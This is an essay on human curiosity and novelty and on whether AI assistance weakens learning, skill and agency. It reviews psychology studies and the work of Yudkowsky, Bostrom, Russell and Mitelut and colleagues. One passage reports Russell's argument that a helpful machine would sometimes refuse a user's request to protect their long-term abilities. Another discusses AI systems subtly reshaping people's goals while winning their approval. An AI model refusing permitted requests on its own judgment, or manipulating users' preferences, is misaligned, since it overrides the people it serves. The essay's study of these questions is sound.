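# The human need for novelty and curiosity, and whether AI assistance weakens human learning

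## What novelty, surprise, curiosity and learning to learn are

Curiosity is the desire to know or understand something. Psychologists call it epistemic curiosity when its object is knowledge, whether or not that knowledge is useful. People also seek novelty, meaning things they have not encountered before, such as an unfamiliar street or a new dish. AI assistants, programs that answer questions and carry out tasks on request, can now settle many questions within seconds. This raises the question of whether people gained something from searching that they do not get from being given the answer.

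Suppose a woman doing a quiz wants to know which instrument its inventors meant to sound like a human singing. She has ruled out the flute and is deciding between the cello and the violin when she gives up and asks an AI assistant, which answers that it was the violin. She has gained a correct answer and saved a few minutes. It is harder to say what she has lost, but it may include the chance to keep trying and find the answer herself, and perhaps a firmer memory of it.

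*Curiosity and the desire for agency* (Metcalfe, Kennedy-Pyers and Vuorre, 2021) describes three experiments in which students at Columbia University read general-knowledge questions and said how curious they were about the answers. They could then click one button to see the whole answer or another to uncover it a letter at a time. The more curious they were, the longer they took to ask for the whole answer. In the second experiment, they waited an average of 4.2 seconds when they were curious and 3.1 when they were not, and they uncovered more letters as hints (3.3 against 2.0). The difference in waiting time was small, and so were the groups, with 24 to 26 students each. Taking hints also went with better recall later, reliably in two of the experiments, but the students chose when to take hints, so the better memory may have more to do with the questions than with the hints. Still, the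 longer waits are hard to reconcile with the idea that curious students wanted only the answer, since that should have made them click sooner.

### Surprise, and why static is dull

It is tempting to say that curious people want to be surprised. Information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s, makes this precise enough to test. The surprise of an event depends on the probability *p* that the observer had given it:

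surprise = −log₂ *p*, in bits.

A fair coin has a 1/2 chance of landing heads, so the surprise of getting heads is 1 bit. An event with a 1/8 chance has a surprise of 3 bits, because 1/8 is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2. An event that is certain to happen has a surprise of zero. The average surprise of a source is its entropy. Seiler and Dan (2024), in *Boredom and curiosity*, illustrate entropy with two messages, one that repeats a single letter twenty times and one made of twenty different letters. The first has an entropy of zero, and the second has about 4.3 bits per letter if all twenty letters are equally likely.

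An old television tuned to no station shows static. If each dot on the screen is black or white with equal chance, each has a surprise of 1 bit, so a screen of 100 by 100 dots has 10,000 bits. The next picture has another 10,000 bits, however long someone has been watching. People still switch static off, so curiosity is not simply a search for surprise.

The studies that Seiler and Dan review found that people get bored in very random surroundings as well as in monotonous ones. Seiler and Dan argue that this is because information has to be received as well as sent. Noise is as unpredictable as anything can be, but people have no framework for interpreting its variations and cannot use them to correct their expectations about the world, so they receive little information from it.

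Static also illustrates two senses of the word "novelty". Every picture of static is new in the loose sense, since nobody has seen that exact pattern of dots before. Some authors use the word more strictly, for what a particular person can still learn something from, and in that sense static is not novel.

### The information gap

The economist and psychologist George Loewenstein offered a better candidate for what curious people are after. In *The psychology of curiosity*, Loewenstein (1994) described curiosity as a "cognitively induced deprivation" that arises when someone perceives a gap in their knowledge or understanding. This information gap is the felt distance between what a person knows and what they want to know, so someone can be ignorant of something without feeling a gap. The woman with the quiz had never known where the violin came from, but she began to mind only when she read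 the question.

That is why curiosity should peak when a person knows something but not everything. On Loewenstein's account a little knowledge sharply raises the amount one wants to know, so at first the gap widens as one learns. Later, knowledge catches up with the wish and the gap closes. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2009), in *The Wick in the Candle of Learning*, checked this with 19 students at the California Institute of Technology, who read 40 trivia questions, guessed silently, and rated both their curiosity and their confidence in the guess. With *P* for confidence, from 0 to 1, the curve that best fitted the ratings was

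curiosity = −0.49 − 0.39*P* + 4.77*P*(1 − *P*),

in standard deviations from each student's own average. The last term does most of the work, since *P*(1 − *P*) is largest when a person is half sure. The curve starts about half a standard deviation below average at no confidence, climbs to about half a standard deviation above it when confidence is near 46%, and drops to almost 0.9 below it at full certainty. In a further experiment students spent scarce tokens, or sat through a wait, to learn the answers they were most curious about, though the answers were of no use to them.

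The hump-shaped curve has held up, but not in every setting. *On the interplay of curiosity, confidence, and importance in knowing information* reports it again with questions about COVID-19, though when the information mattered to people, curiosity was highest at low to moderate confidence. *Knowledge Gap Illustrations Spark Curiosity* (Frede, Bardach and colleagues, 2026) reviews work by Dubey and Griffiths, who found that the shape depends on what people expect to need. People are most curious about things they half know when they are more likely to encounter those things again. If everything is equally likely to come up again, they are most curious about what they know least.

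Frede and colleagues also tested whether people have to notice the gap in their knowledge. In two experiments, with 501 and 511 participants, people took a test on elephant conservation in Botswana and then decided whether to read each chapter of an article on the topic. Half of them saw a bar that showed how much they already knew about each chapter. When the bar was one-third or two-thirds full, they were more likely to read the chapter than people who saw no bar.

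Noticing a gap in one's knowledge is not enough to cause curiosity either. If it were, "encyclopedias would be addictive", write Erdemli, Audrin and Sander (2025) in *An Integrative Appraisal Model of Epistemic Curiosity*. They propose that people judge a gap, quickly and mostly without deliberation, by its relevance, its novelty and their own ability to cope with what they might find. A gap that matters but that the person cannot cope with produces anxiety and avoidance. For example, someone who could leave an unfaithful spouse may want to know about an affair, while someone who could not afford to leave may prefer not to know.

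Researchers disagree more deeply about how curiosity feels. Loewenstein described it as a feeling of deprivation, which an answer relieves. Others treat it as the anticipation of a reward, and Kang and colleagues found that the caudate, a brain region that earlier work had linked to expected rewards, was more active when people were more curious. The two views may be compatible, since *The Desire for Knowledge and Wisdom* describes an unsolved puzzle as something that can both torment a person and spur them to search for the answer. The assistant would have relieved any discomfort the woman with the quiz felt from not knowing, but if she also enjoyed closing in on the answer, it cut that enjoyment short.

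### Boredom pushes, curiosity pulls

People sometimes look for something new without a gap in their knowledge to fill. A patient leafing through a magazine in a waiting room may have no question in mind. Seiler and Dan attribute this kind of search to boredom, which they define as wanting a satisfying activity but failing to engage in one. They compare it to hunger, which almost any food will satisfy. Curiosity is more like an appetite for a particular dish. Boredom makes people want to escape monotony but doesn't direct them to anything specific. Bored people in experiments have looked at distressing pictures and even given themselves electric shocks.

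If this is right, boredom and curiosity should lead people to know different things. Seiler and Dan hypothesize that boredom without curiosity produces broad, shallow knowledge, while curiosity without boredom produces dense knowledge of a few subjects, but they leave this for others to test. The distinction also depends partly on terminology, since some psychologists use "diversive" curiosity to mean exploration without a specific question, much of which Seiler and Dan would attribute to boredom. It is still useful because something that relieves boredom, such as an endless stream of videos, may not answer any question the viewer had.

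### Learning progress

The information gap concerns single questions. For skills, and for anything a person practises, researchers use a measure that deals with static directly. Learning progress is the rate at which performance or predictions improve with practice, and the simplest way to compute it is

learning progress = recent performance − earlier performance.

Imagine a person who divides an afternoon between adding small numbers, telling two similar birdsongs apart, and guessing coin tosses.

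| Task | Earlier success | Recent success | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: small sums | 95% | 95% | 0 |
| Learnable: birdsongs | 50% | 70% | +20 points |
| Random: coin tosses | 50% | 50% | 0 |

Each coin toss still produces 1 bit of surprise, but the person gets no better at guessing the result. Someone who followed surprise would stay with the coin, while someone who followed learning progress would go to the birdsongs and leave them once the score levelled off. There is some evidence, mostly from studies of which goals people pursue, that people partly follow learning progress.

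The table's formula for learning progress is not settled. In *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024) point out that simple subtraction misleads learners when performance falls. If the birdsong score drops from 70% to 50%, learning progress is −20 points, and a learner guided by that number will avoid the task just when it needs attention. They propose ignoring the minus sign, so that a change in either direction encourages exploration. In one experiment they cite, people tried new responses about 5% of the time while a task was stable and about 40% of the time shortly after it changed, which fits their version better. They acknowledge that there is no standard formula and that few experiments have compared the candidates. Neither version can distinguish a hopeless task from a learnable one that the person has not yet worked out how to approach,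 because performance can stay flat at 50% on both.

### Harlow's monkeys and learning to learn

Psychologists use the term "learning to learn" for getting better at learning whatever comes next, rather than at one subject such as birdsongs. Thomas, in *Learning to Learn*, defines it by the observation that earlier learning often makes later learning easier. The classic demonstration is an experiment that the psychologist Harry Harlow published in 1949. Medin (1972) reviews it and two decades of follow-up work in *Role of Reinforcement in Discrimination Learning Set in Monkeys*.

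In Harlow's experiment, a monkey saw two different objects, one of which covered a piece of food, and moved one of them aside. The same pair came back for several more trials, with the food always under the same object, and then a new pair replaced it. The monkey could only guess on the first trial with each pair. On the second, a monkey that understood how these problems worked could get the food by choosing the same object again if it had covered food and switching if it hadn't. Harlow's monkeys went through 344 problems. Their second-trial choices were right 52% of the time on the first eight problems, which is close to chance, and more than 90% of the time on the last 112.

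The monkeys had therefore gained at least 38 points on second trials alone, and none of the gain came from learning about a particular pair of objects. They also hadn't learned to choose a common feature, such as the color red, since the features that went with food changed from problem to problem. Harlow called the result a learning set and wrote that the monkeys had acquired a "generalized ability to learn any discrimination problem".

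He also doubted that the monkeys remembered much about the individual problems, but in later work, monkeys with long training on 72 pairs still chose correctly about 90% of the time one to seven months afterwards. Medin argued that the improvement need not involve any complex abstraction, because monkeys could improve by generalising their expectations of reward from one problem to the next. The term therefore describes an improvement without specifying what kind of thinking produces it.

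Practising on varied problems may help monkeys solve new ones. In a study by Riopelle and Moon, some monkeys met seven familiar problems and three new ones each day, while others met ten new ones. Monkeys whose familiar problems kept the same answers soon solved them perfectly, but when every problem was new, the monkeys that had practised only on new problems did better. The objects themselves may not need to vary as much. In an earlier study, five monkeys practised with just four objects, in every combination, and then did excellently on new objects. Harlow thought a tendency to explore caused one of the monkeys' typical errors, trying the other object after they had already found the food.

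### What help may do to a person

Cognitive offloading is using something outside the head, such as a shopping list, a calculator or an AI system, to do mental work. The woman with the quiz offloaded one small memory search, which hardly matters by itself. Enfeeblement is the loss of people's abilities, or of their will to use them, because machines do the work. To tell whether it has happened, we have to measure unassisted performance, which is how well a person does once the help is gone, and persistence, which is the willingness to keep working on a hard problem.

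Agency is the capacity to form goals, choose among options and bring about what one has chosen. Autonomy is directing one's life by goals and reasons one endorses. A person can have plenty of agency but little autonomy, like a gambler who arranges his whole week around a casino he wishes he could stay away from.

Something has final value if it is valuable for its own sake, and instrumental value if it is valuable for what it brings about. If searching has only instrumental value, people lose nothing when an assistant gives them the same knowledge and skill sooner. But if searching also has final value, they miss something valuable by not doing it, even when the assistant's answer is perfect.

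Three competing views are that people value novelty for its own sake, that helpful machines can weaken people even while following every instruction, and that tools free people to learn other things. One disputed question is whether novelty is only a preference or a basic psychological need, meaning an experience everyone requires to function and grow well, whether or not they want it. Others are whether a predictable life is a loss of agency, whether instant answers weaken curiosity and learning to learn, and whether AI help reduces skill and persistence, which experimenters have begun to measure.

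## The view that people value novelty for its own sake

The case that novelty is valuable for its own sake rests mainly on thought experiments about lives that have everything except novelty. The central one comes from *Permutation City*, a 1994 novel by Greg Egan in which people live on as software and can edit their own minds. One of them, Peer, carves table legs. He has 162,329 in his warehouse and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000. Earlier, he proved new theorems, wrote over three hundred comic operas and studied the brain for sixty-seven years. Each pursuit engrossed him completely until a part of his software, the exoself, replaced it with another.

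In *Complex Novelty* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, calls this passage "utterly horrifying". Peer enjoys his work, harms nobody and lacks nothing he wants, so if his life has gone wrong, the fault can't lie in how it feels to him. Yudkowsky objects that the latest table leg taught Peer nothing he hadn't learned from the 162,328 before it. "A mind that changes so little in life's course is scarcely experiencing time," he writes. On this view, an activity that teaches nothing new isn't novel, even if every piece of wood has its own grain. This is the strict sense of novelty, which also excludes television static.

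One reader pointed out that Egan's plot is less bleak than Yudkowsky suggests. Yudkowsky thinks Peer has run out of better things to do, but in the novel the exoself changes Peer's vocation at random intervals. The reader seems to be right, and the correction makes the example more useful, because Peer could still learn a great deal but has stopped caring whether he does. Someone who values novelty only because it is useful or pleasant has no grounds for objecting to this indifference.

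### Learning uses up fun

Novelty in the strict sense doesn't last, because learning removes it. As Yudkowsky puts it, "you can't have the same stroke of genius twice". A person who solves a Rubik's Cube for the first time may discover that some sequences of turns swap a few pieces and leave the rest alone, and that certain arrangements are impossible to reach. A second Cube may still be hard, but the person has less to learn from it, and a bigger Cube adds little.

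Clever people learn faster, but that doesn't have to leave them with less to look forward to, as this view seems to imply. Yudkowsky jokes that if it did, Peer's best hope would be to become so stupid that every table leg was a fresh challenge. Problems are worth doing when they are neither trivial nor impossible for the person. A chimpanzee, for example, would get very little out of a Rubik's Cube. Learning makes some problems too easy, but it also brings others within reach. Someone who has solved the Cube will find it easier to invent group theory, the mathematics of symmetry.

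Whether the supply could run out altogether is a harder question. Yudkowsky looks for a hint in the busy beaver numbers. The *N*th number is the most steps that a program with *N* internal states can run on a standard simple computer before stopping, ignoring programs that never stop. The first four are 1, 6, 21 and 107. No program can calculate them all, because such a program could be used to determine whether any given program ever stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do that. So no finished theory of how smaller programs behave can cover all the larger ones.

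Yudkowsky calls this suggestive rather than conclusive, and he allows that a reader may not want to spend eternity on it. One commenter on *Complex Novelty* saw no difference between solving the umpteenth irrelevant mathematical problem and turning the umpteenth table leg. That seems right about some problems. Yudkowsky's own example of a trivial insight is that 845 × 109 = 92,105, which is new to almost everyone and worth almost nothing to learn. So a fact isn't valuable just because it is new. Yudkowsky prefers "deep" insights, which make many later problems easier. That sounds like usefulness again, although people may work on those later problems for their own sake.

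### Which activities may repeat

People don't mind breathing the same way every day, so a rule against repetition needs limits. In *In Praise of Boredom* (2009), Yudkowsky sorts activities by level. At the bottom are activities such as breathing and cell division, which support everything else and leave little room for variety. At the top are thinking and changing one's beliefs when the evidence changes. These stay the same for a lifetime, but what people think about varies enormously. A scientist would not have a richer life if she tired of following the evidence and chose to believe whatever she read on an internet forum.

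Yudkowsky proposes that, in the long run, boredom should push people to seek novelty in the activities that fill their days. Playing the same level of *Super Mario Brothers* forever should be boring, even if the shade of the pixels changed each time. He doubts that human boredom works exactly this way.

The levels are hard to keep apart. Yudkowsky imagines a conscious chess computer that enjoys its games because each one brings new positions. Then it becomes able to see its own program and finds that it runs the same routine at every move. He admits a small fear that fully understanding intelligence would have the same effect on him. Whether the computer's life is repetitive depends on how closely one looks, and Yudkowsky advises looking at the middle level without explaining how to identify it.

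Plenty of people are bored by the work that pays their rent, so serving a further goal isn't enough to keep an activity from becoming boring. This contradicts a simpler account some readers offered, in which people don't tire of anything that serves a further goal. On that account, players don't get bored with making Mario jump because jumping is how he reaches the next platform.

### Exploring as a means and as an end

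Yudkowsky also gives an evolutionary explanation of why people value novelty. Animals that only repeated what had worked before would have missed better options, so evolution favoured a feeling that pushed them to try other things. The feeling then became independent of its purpose, so people explore even when they expect to gain nothing by it, just as they enjoy sex when they are using birth control.

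An agent that cared only about results would explore differently. Suppose a hotel guest has a favourite dish that he rates 7 out of 10. The menu has one other dish, with a 20% chance of being a 9 and an 80% chance of being a 5. On the night he tries it he can expect 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.8. From then on he can order whichever dish is better, so he can expect 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 7 = 7.4 a night. With *n* dinners left, his expected totals are

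try the new dish: 5.8 + 7.4(*n* − 1)

stay with the favourite: 7*n*

Trying the new dish is better if he has more than four dinners left. A guest staying thirty nights should try it on the first night and then eat the better dish for the other twenty-nine. The calculation gives him no reason to change dishes on night twenty. A guest who valued new dishes for their own sake might want one even if he were certain it would taste worse.

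This choice between trying new options and using the best one found so far is the exploration-exploitation tradeoff. In *In Praise of Boredom*, Yudkowsky applies it to an ideal optimiser whose only goal is to make paperclips. At first it would put a lot of effort into finding better methods. As the improvements got smaller, it would do less research, and eventually it would just repeat the best known method. The optimiser would lose nothing by its own standards, but Yudkowsky thinks the result would be nearly worthless by ours. He names boredom, sympathy and consciousness as the three human qualities whose loss would remove most of the future's value.

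Evolutionary history explains why people explore for the sake of exploring, but it doesn't show that they are right to. Evolution also left people with a taste for more sugar than is good for them, and few would say sugar is valuable for its own sake. The argument must also show that people approve of their curiosity when they think about it. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that people enjoy following their curiosity, tend to endorse that enjoyment, and see knowledge as worth pursuing for itself. This endorsement is separate from the impulse, since most people who crave sugar would be glad to lose the craving, while far fewer would be glad to lose their curiosity.

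### People who like repetition

The essay on boredom first appeared on Overcoming Bias, the blog of the economist Robin Hanson. A commenter whom others addressed as Robin, almost certainly Hanson, asked whether this was "the Eliezer concept of boring, instead of the human concept". He wrote that many people are happy to keep winning in the same way year after year, as long as the money and status keep coming. When they do want something new, such as a new car every year, they want it as a sign of status and don't expect to learn from it.

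Other readers of *In Praise of Boredom* replied that such lives are less repetitive than they look. The same people would not eat the same meal every day or watch the same film every time they went to the cinema. Somebody who has played *Mario Kart* thousands of times may be noticing details that a newcomer would miss, or may be playing with friends, who are far less predictable than the game. But this reply can make almost any activity count as novel, and another commenter objected that if even watching the same film again counts, the word has lost its ordinary meaning.

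Measuring learning progress can help show whether a familiar game still offers a player something new. If her lap times are still falling after a thousand races, she is still learning. If her times have been flat for years, and she plays alone and enjoys it as much as ever, she is a counterexample to the claim that everyone wants novelty. There are probably many people like her. Yudkowsky could answer that he is describing what makes a life good, even if some people don't want it, but then he can't use what people want as evidence.

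The weaker claim that novelty is one of several things valuable for their own sake is easier to defend. When Yudkowsky wrote that he could see himself carving one table leg if it had something to teach him, a reader asked whether he wouldn't go on to carve four, so that he would have a table. The reader wanted some respect for the pleasure of doing things without having to justify their educational value. Someone who grants this can still think that Peer is missing something, but not that everything he does is worthless. Psychologists have tested the separate question of whether people need novelty to function well.

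### Whether every capable mind would explore anyway

One can also accept that exploring matters but deny that an agent must value it for its own sake. Any capable agent has to look for better options and stop searching where it has already looked. Some of Yudkowsky's critics have concluded that every intelligent mind would develop boredom as a tool, and that nobody therefore has to take special care to preserve it.

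*Curiosity Isn't Convergent* answers that an agent could get the benefits of human curiosity in other ways. It could estimate the value of a piece of information, meaning how much better it could expect to do with that information. Such estimates might miss the treasure that people sometimes find by digging in an odd patch of soil for no reason, but an agent could notice that investigating oddities has been useful in the past and make a policy of it. It might always look into strange squawking in the bathroom, and check discoloured soil when that took little effort, without having to enjoy either. Human curiosity is also not especially well directed. For a long time people were satisfied with the explanation that Thor was throwing lightning bolts, and students who hear the real explanation are often bored by the mathematics.

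An agent like this would also have no reason to acquire a love of discovery. The supplement compares acquiring one to taking a pill that makes people feel delighted whenever they open a car door. Opening car doors is useful for getting to the shops, but someone who loved doing it might keep opening and closing the door without ever getting in. In another example, a superintelligence with a billion galaxies to use wants only tasty cheesecake. It spends a million years and one galaxy trying every plausible recipe once, then makes the best one until the end of time.

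These arguments are about possible minds, and the supplement acknowledges that actual AI systems might pick up something like curiosity from their training. The arguments do show that exploring because it is useful is different from exploring for its own sake. Critics can still reply that the difference would take a very long time to appear. One of them argued that learning how to spread through a galaxy would keep an agent busy for ages. The point is stronger on a human scale, since hardly anyone lives long enough to run out of useful things to learn. For most of history, then, people who explored for its own sake would have behaved much like people who explored for results.

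Helpful machines separate the two much sooner, because they can give people the results of a search that those people didn't make themselves. Yudkowsky describes aliens who play the most exciting level of the most exciting game over and over, while AIs without consciousness do the "drudgework" of looking for a better one. This division of labour makes sense if exploring is valuable only for what it finds. The woman who asked an AI assistant about the violin divided the work the same way on a much smaller scale.

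### Editing boredom out

If boredom is the trouble with a repetitive life, one could remove the boredom instead of the repetition. *Against Against Boredom*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the point with a simple learning agent. The agent feels pleasure when its situation improves and pain when it gets worse:

feeling = change in how good things are.

Once it has reached the best state it can find, nothing changes and it feels nothing. But its designer could have added a constant:

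feeling = change in how good things are + *c*.

If *c* is positive, the agent will be blissful even if nothing ever changes. It will still make the same choices as before, because *c* adds the same amount to every option.

A reply to *Against Against Boredom* objects that such an edit would improve our feelings but not our well-being. It adds that we could fill the world with interesting things instead. Anyone who thinks well-being consists of feelings will reject the first point. Peer is an example of a successful edit, so the two sides are again disagreeing about him.

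*Curiosity Isn't Convergent* explains why an AI would refuse human emotions, and its argument also applies to novelty. If a pill made you care only about making tiny titanium cubes, you would then beg not to be changed back, since that would mean fewer cubes. This gives you no reason to take the pill now. Likewise, if you care about novelty, knowing that you wouldn't miss it after being edited gives you no reason to accept the edit. But the argument only supports keeping the values a person already has, so somebody who had never cared about novelty could use it to refuse a pill that would make him care.

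It may also be possible to remove the unpleasantness of boredom and still have people explore. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), in a passage quoted by a *Book review* on LessWrong, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests replacing pain with an invisible layer of sensors that would pull a person's hand off a hot plate without hurting. A painless prompt to try something else could replace boredom in the same way. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't require people to suffer from boredom, as long as they keep finding new things and caring about them.

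### Boredom and boringness

*Deep Utopia* is about a world in which machines do everything better than people can. In his review of the book, Hammerton (2024) notes that even studying would become pointless there, since AI could write knowledge and skills directly into people's brains. The inhabitants could also switch off boredom, but this would not make their lives less boring, because boringness is a property of the life rather than a feeling. Peer's life, for example, is boring even though he is never bored.

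A life can be interesting because the person finds it so, or because of what it objectively contains. If only the experience counts, a machine could provide it by adjusting someone's brain, or by supplying endless puzzles that feel like discoveries and teach nothing. On the second view, the person has to make actual discoveries. The table-leg argument depends at least partly on the second view, because Peer already has the experience.

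Bostrom takes objective interest seriously but expects it to peak around the time people develop superintelligent machines and then decline, because the most important discoveries will have been made. He doesn't think life after that would have to be tedious. In a passage quoted in Scott Alexander's *Book Review* of *Deep Utopia*, he compares it to a kaleidoscope, which keeps producing new patterns from fixed rules. Yudkowsky's point about pixels is a reason to doubt the comparison. People go on learning from chess for decades although its rules are fixed too, but someone who understands how a kaleidoscope works may learn nothing from the next pattern. Bostrom also suggests that people who ran out of art could adjust their standards of interest slightly to notice finer differences, though repeated adjustments could leave them fascinated by things as ordinary as table legs.

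He is more persuasive when he questions how much the value of an experience depends on interest. He points out that the 162,330th cup of tea (one more than Peer's count of table legs), drunk on a 200th birthday, may be worth as much as one drunk a century earlier. People can enjoy tea without editing their minds, and few would be horrified by a long life that included a lot of it. Repetition seems to become a loss when it crowds out everything else.

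Bostrom doesn't settle how to weigh interest against other goods, or even which kind of interest matters. Hammerton complains that the book never explains how to weigh one source of value against another, which readers would need to know to judge whether its utopia is worth having. The LessWrong *Book review* reports that Bostrom's many pages on interestingness convinced the reviewer only that he himself was confused about which kind he valued.

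### A reason without a measure

If the argument succeeds, people who build or use helpful machines have a reason to leave things for people to discover, even when a machine would find the answer sooner and being told it would make nobody less skilled. Other reasons can outweigh this one. A doctor with a seriously ill patient should accept the correct diagnosis from any source, because the pleasure of working it out matters very little compared with the patient's life. With a quiz question, there is little reason not to let people work out the answer themselves.

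The argument doesn't establish how many things to leave for people to learn. Counting lessons doesn't settle this, because the product of 845 and 109 would count as much as the insight that some arrangements of a Rubik's Cube are impossible. Measuring how much a person changes doesn't settle it either. Bostrom remarks that his lectures will probably never be as interesting to his students as the toy xylophone they got when they turned one. A baby learns faster than any adult in percentage terms, but adults can understand more sophisticated things, and Bostrom doesn't say how to weigh one against the other.

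In an interview with Johnathan Bi, Bostrom said that people who expected to live for a very long time might not want to hear the answers to all the great questions at once, because "ignorance might become a scarce commodity". He suggested they could save some mysteries for a special occasion, like bottles of rare champagne. Bostrom himself, though, has worked on the questions where it might matter to have the answer now instead of in a few hundred years, because he expected machines or enhanced humans to overtake today's philosophers (Bi, 2025, *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom*).

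## The view that obedient, helpful machines can weaken people

The enfeeblement argument holds that a machine can do everything its users ask, and do it well, yet still leave them worse off because they gradually lose the ability or the will to manage without it. This concern is separate from valuing novelty for its own sake, which someone could do even if help left people's abilities unchanged.

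Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who wrote a widely used AI textbook, made the argument in *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, a 2020 80,000 Hours podcast interview with Rob Wiblin. He starts from the principle that a machine's only purpose should be to satisfy human preferences. Some of those preferences are long-term, and "human beings in the long run do not want to be enfeebled". So a well-designed machine would sometimes refuse a request, saying, "No, I'm not going to help you tie your shoelaces", just as parents eventually stop tying a child's shoelaces and let the child work it out.

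This makes sense only if a request can be a poor guide to what someone prefers. Russell thinks it often is. His example is that people keep burning fossil fuels even though they don't prefer the result, an Earth that is mostly uninhabitable for centuries. Some people describe their use of AI in a similar way. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of how young adults see dependence on AI, one participant admitted turning to chatbots too quickly despite knowing it would probably be good to do the work unaided. Another, a programmer, had noticed their coding skills fading as they spent less time writing code and more time reviewing it. These are people's impressions of their own skills, not measurements, but they show people asking for help they think they would be better off without.

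People can become dependent on AI without choosing to. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes enfeeblement as the result of "countless small decisions to delegate cognitive tasks to AI". Obedient systems don't prevent this, because each request concerns a single task and not the skill a person would have exercised by doing it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) treats the loss of skill as a form of misalignment, in which systems optimised to be helpful now may undermine what people can do later.

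### When the helper changes what people want

Russell's machine would protect people's abilities because people want it to. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that this is not enough, because a machine can also change what people want. By an intent-aligned system they mean one that chooses the action it expects a person to approve of, given the person's goal. Their argument has roughly four premises:

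1. People's intentions depend partly on outside influences, which include the AI systems they use.
2. An intent-aligned system succeeds by winning approval, and people with simple, predictable goals are easier to satisfy than people with complicated ones.
3. A sufficiently capable system will therefore tend to simplify people's goals, even if it never seeks power for itself.
4. People will not reliably notice, because feeling in control is different from being in control.

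If all four premises are true, people could approve of every step while their options disappear. The fourth draws on research into how people recognise their own actions. On one theory, the brain predicts what an action will do and compares the prediction with what happens. When they match, the person feels that they caused the result. A man can tell from that feeling that he raised his own arm, but not who gave him the idea.

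The third premise is more doubtful. A program can predict what people will approve of without being trained to change them. According to Russell, a recommendation program that learns by trial and error which choices bring in the most clicks over time can get more clicks by making its users more predictable. He contrasts this with a program that learns from examples of what people liked, which may narrow their interests but doesn't seem to be trained to push them in a particular direction. So whether the premise holds depends on how developers train a system and what they reward it for. Russell also called his account of social media hypothetical, because he hadn't seen the companies' code.

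Mitelut and colleagues also give a formal model, in which a person's agency is the total value of the goals open to them:

agency = *f*(*g*₁) + *f*(*g*₂) + … + *f*(*g*ₙ).

The function *f* scores each goal *g* by how much it would contribute to the person's well-being and how able the person is to achieve it. For example, a woman might have two goals, cooking and playing the violin, each with a score of 5. If an assistant's advice changes the scores to 2 for cooking and 9 for the violin, her total rises from 10 to 11, even though her cooking score has fallen by more than half. To discourage such trades, the model multiplies the new score of any goal that has fallen by a penalty factor, ζ. If ζ is 0.25, the new total is 0.25 × 2 + 9 = 9.5, so the advice counts as a loss.

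The penalty vanishes when a goal disappears altogether, which is the case Mitelut and colleagues introduced it to prevent. If the advice reduces the cooking goal to 0 and raises the violin goal to 11, the new total is ζ × 0 + 11 = 11, whatever the value of ζ. Penalising the size of the fall, here 5 points, would solve this.

They also ran simulations in which a person chooses 10,000 times among four options that are equally good on average. When the value of each option drifted at random, the person kept choosing all four about equally often. Then they added an AI system that recommended the option it judged best and slightly raised that option's value. Each increase was only 1/200 the size of the random influence, but a single option eventually crowded out the rest. The person also collected more reward than before and so, like Peer with his table legs, had nothing to complain about.

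The result is less surprising given that pushes in the same direction add up, while random ones partly cancel out. Ten thousand nudges, each 1/200 the size of a full push, add up to 50 full pushes. An AI system with access only to the initial option values also narrowed the person's choices, though less severely. When Mitelut and colleagues limited how far the system could move the values, the options remained, a result they call trivial.

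In another simulation, the AI system only watched a person choose at random among four options, but it still favoured some over others. The options gave a reward of 1 every time, 4 a quarter of the time, 10 a tenth of the time, or 100 once in a hundred tries, so each was worth 1 on average. The system ranked them first 23%, 28%, 31% and 18% of the time respectively, because its estimates rose and fell with the rewards it happened to see. An assistant could therefore begin to favour one option without good reason.

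The simulations show that small, steady influences can matter, but they don't show that real assistants exert them. The simulated AI system raised the value of whatever it recommended because it was programmed to. Mitelut and colleagues claim that AI systems will necessarily develop in this direction, which goes far beyond what the simulations can support. The simulated person also has no skills to lose, so the simulations model a loss of options rather than abilities.

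The formal model has a similar gap. It measures what a person can achieve with the means available, and an assistant is one of those means. By this measure, a man who has forgotten how to cook but owns a machine that cooks superbly has lost nothing as long as the machine works.

### Thirty tasks

A small calculation shows when a loss of skill matters. Suppose someone has 30 similar tasks, such as finding the faults in short computer programs. At first they succeed half the time on their own. Their success rate rises by 5 percentage points with each task they do alone, up to a ceiling of 95%. Their assistant succeeds 95% of the time, but they learn nothing by using it.

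The person's chance of success rises by five percentage points with each task done alone, from 50% on the first to 95% on the tenth, so they can expect 7.25 successes in those ten tasks. With help, they would expect 9.5.

| What the person does | Calculation | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|
| Uses help throughout | 30 × 0.95 | 28.5 |
| Does ten tasks alone, then 20 more alone | 7.25 + 19 | 26.25 |
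| Uses help for ten, then does 20 alone and learns | 9.5 + 7.25 + 9.5 | 26.25 |
| Uses help for ten, then does 20 alone but no longer learns | 9.5 + 10 | 19.5 |

Using the help throughout gives the best result if the help never stops. If it stops after ten tasks, using it still wasn't a mistake, because the person learns the same things ten tasks later and ends up with the same total. The total falls below 26.25 only if the person no longer learns once the help has gone.

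If successes are all that matter, help does harm only if it fails or ends and the person is by then unable or unwilling to learn. Someone who opposes the help when either condition is missing has to say that ability matters for its own sake.

The same numbers show how likely the loss of help would have to be. Practising first costs 2.25 successes compared with using help throughout. Suppose there is a probability *q* that the help disappears after ten tasks and that the person can't learn afterwards. The expected total for someone who starts with help is then

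28.5 − 9*q*,

which equals 26.25 when *q* is 1/4. If the chance is higher than that, the person should practise first. Practice works like insurance, which costs a little every time and pays out only in bad cases. Different numbers would give a different threshold, but whether to practise would still depend on how reliable the help is and how hard it is to learn later.

### When the help fails

Help often does end, because subscriptions lapse, networks go down, and many examinations forbid it. Help can also continue but be wrong. The assistant in the example fails an average of 1.5 tasks out of 30, and a person who has never learned the work may not be able to tell which ones. *The AI Risk Spectrum* warns that people who delegate a lot may lose the ability to recognise bad recommendations, which would make the help less reliable in practice even if the assistant stayed the same.

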